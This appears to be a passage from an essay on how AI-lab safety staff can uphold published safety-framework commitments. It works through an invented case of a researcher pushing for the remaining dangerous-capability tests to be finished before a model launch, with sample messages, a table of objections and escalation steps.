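Openly rewriting a commitment is better than quietly breaking it, because people can argue about the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment without a record of changes. Anthropic published the reasons for its changes, and California now requires large developers to justify material changes publicly.

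When leaders propose to loosen a rule, safety staff can press for the new wording to apply only to later models, so that nobody changes the rule to rescue a launch already in trouble. They can also press for a replacement. If the old clause required a pause, the new one might require the board to hear the case for going ahead and record its reasons. Leaders who say they are dropping a rule because it was badly designed will find it awkward to refuse a better-designed replacement.

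### A worked example: one week before launch

No controlled study seems to have tested any of these tactics inside an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which participants read or imagined a request, and from surveys and interviews in other industries. The invented case below is therefore an informed guess about what would work.

A company plans to release a model on Thursday 19 March. In its safety framework it has promised to finish 90 hacking tests on the final version of any model before releasing it to outsiders, and to have its safety committee review the results. The team ran all 90 on a version from late February, but training continued for two more weeks. On the morning of Thursday 12 March, the team has repeated 30 of the tests on the final version and can do six a day. At that rate it will finish on Saturday 21 March, two days after the launch.

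The researcher in charge works out the alternatives before writing to anyone. With three times as many computers from Saturday 14 March, her team could finish on Monday 16 March, in time for the committee. Without them, the committee could meet on Monday 23 March and the company could launch the next day. She asks the training team informally whether it could lend the machines, and learns that this would slow its work for three days. Then she writes to the executive in charge of the launch:

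> "We promised in our framework to finish the hacking tests on the final model before any outside release. We have done 30 of 90, and at this rate we will finish on the 21st. If the training team lends us computers from Saturday to Monday, we can still launch on the 19th. Otherwise I am asking you to move the launch to the 24th. The tests we haven't repeated include all the attacks on well-defended networks, and the model has changed since we last ran them. Could you tell me by noon tomorrow which you prefer?"

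Her message contains the promise, the reason for it and two ways of keeping it, one of which does not change the launch date. She doesn't say the model is dangerous, because she doesn't know that. She also leaves out the law, since the construction staff used legal arguments only after other arguments had failed, and an early threat might make the executive call a lawyer instead of the training team.

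He may object in several ways, and some of his objections could be right.

| Objection | Her reply | When he would have a point |
|---|---|---|
| "You ran these tests in February." | "We trained the model for two more weeks. On the 30 tests we repeated, it now passes nine instead of five." | If the model had not changed since February |
| "Thirty tests are a big enough sample." | "We ran the quickest ones first, so the hardest are still to come." | If the framework allowed a sample and someone had chosen the 30 at random |
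| "It's only a preview for 200 customers." | "They are still outsiders, and we promised to test before any outside release." | If the framework had a separate rule for previews |
| "Training can't spare the computers." | "Then we have to choose between slowing them for three days and launching five days late. Who can decide that?" | If the loan would ruin a run that the team could not restart |
| "Our competitor launches on Monday." | "What would we lose by launching on the 24th instead of the 19th?" | If the framework allowed an exception and the right person had granted it in writing |

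The increase from five passes to nine is her best evidence. It is too small to prove that the model is dangerous, but it shows that the February results are no longer a reliable guide to the final version. If the number had stayed at five, she should say so. The promise would still apply, but the executive would have a better case for asking the committee to accept the older results.

She also has to decide when to go over his head. The loan is the cheapest solution, but it works only if the computers arrive by Monday morning. By Monday afternoon, the only choices left will be a delay or a breach. If she has no answer by noon on Friday, she should tell him in person that she is going to write to the head of the safety committee, then send the message that afternoon with a copy to him. Telling him first gives him a last chance to agree and makes it harder for him to say that she went behind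 his back. If a respected engineer from the training team has checked her figures, the engineer's name should be on the message too.

In that message she asks whether the committee knows the tests are incomplete and whether anyone has approved an exception. She can also now mention that California may fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The head of the committee is more likely than the launch executive to find this useful, because someone will eventually ask what the committee knew.

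If the committee considers the facts and decides that the February results are enough under its reading of the clause, she has lost an argument about interpretation. She can ask the committee to record its reasoning, have the remaining tests finished after the launch, and agree on what result would lead the company to withdraw the model. If she thinks the reading is plainly wrong, she can still file a formal report.

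If nobody disputes that the clause requires the tests and the launch is going ahead anyway, she should use the formal channel by Tuesday, while there is still time to act, and refuse to sign anything stating that the tests are complete. If the company has not responded by Wednesday, she will need advice from her own lawyer about reporting to the authorities. The launch may still happen on Thursday, but either the executives who approve it will know that about 18 of the 90 tests are missing, or there will be a record of who failed to tell them.
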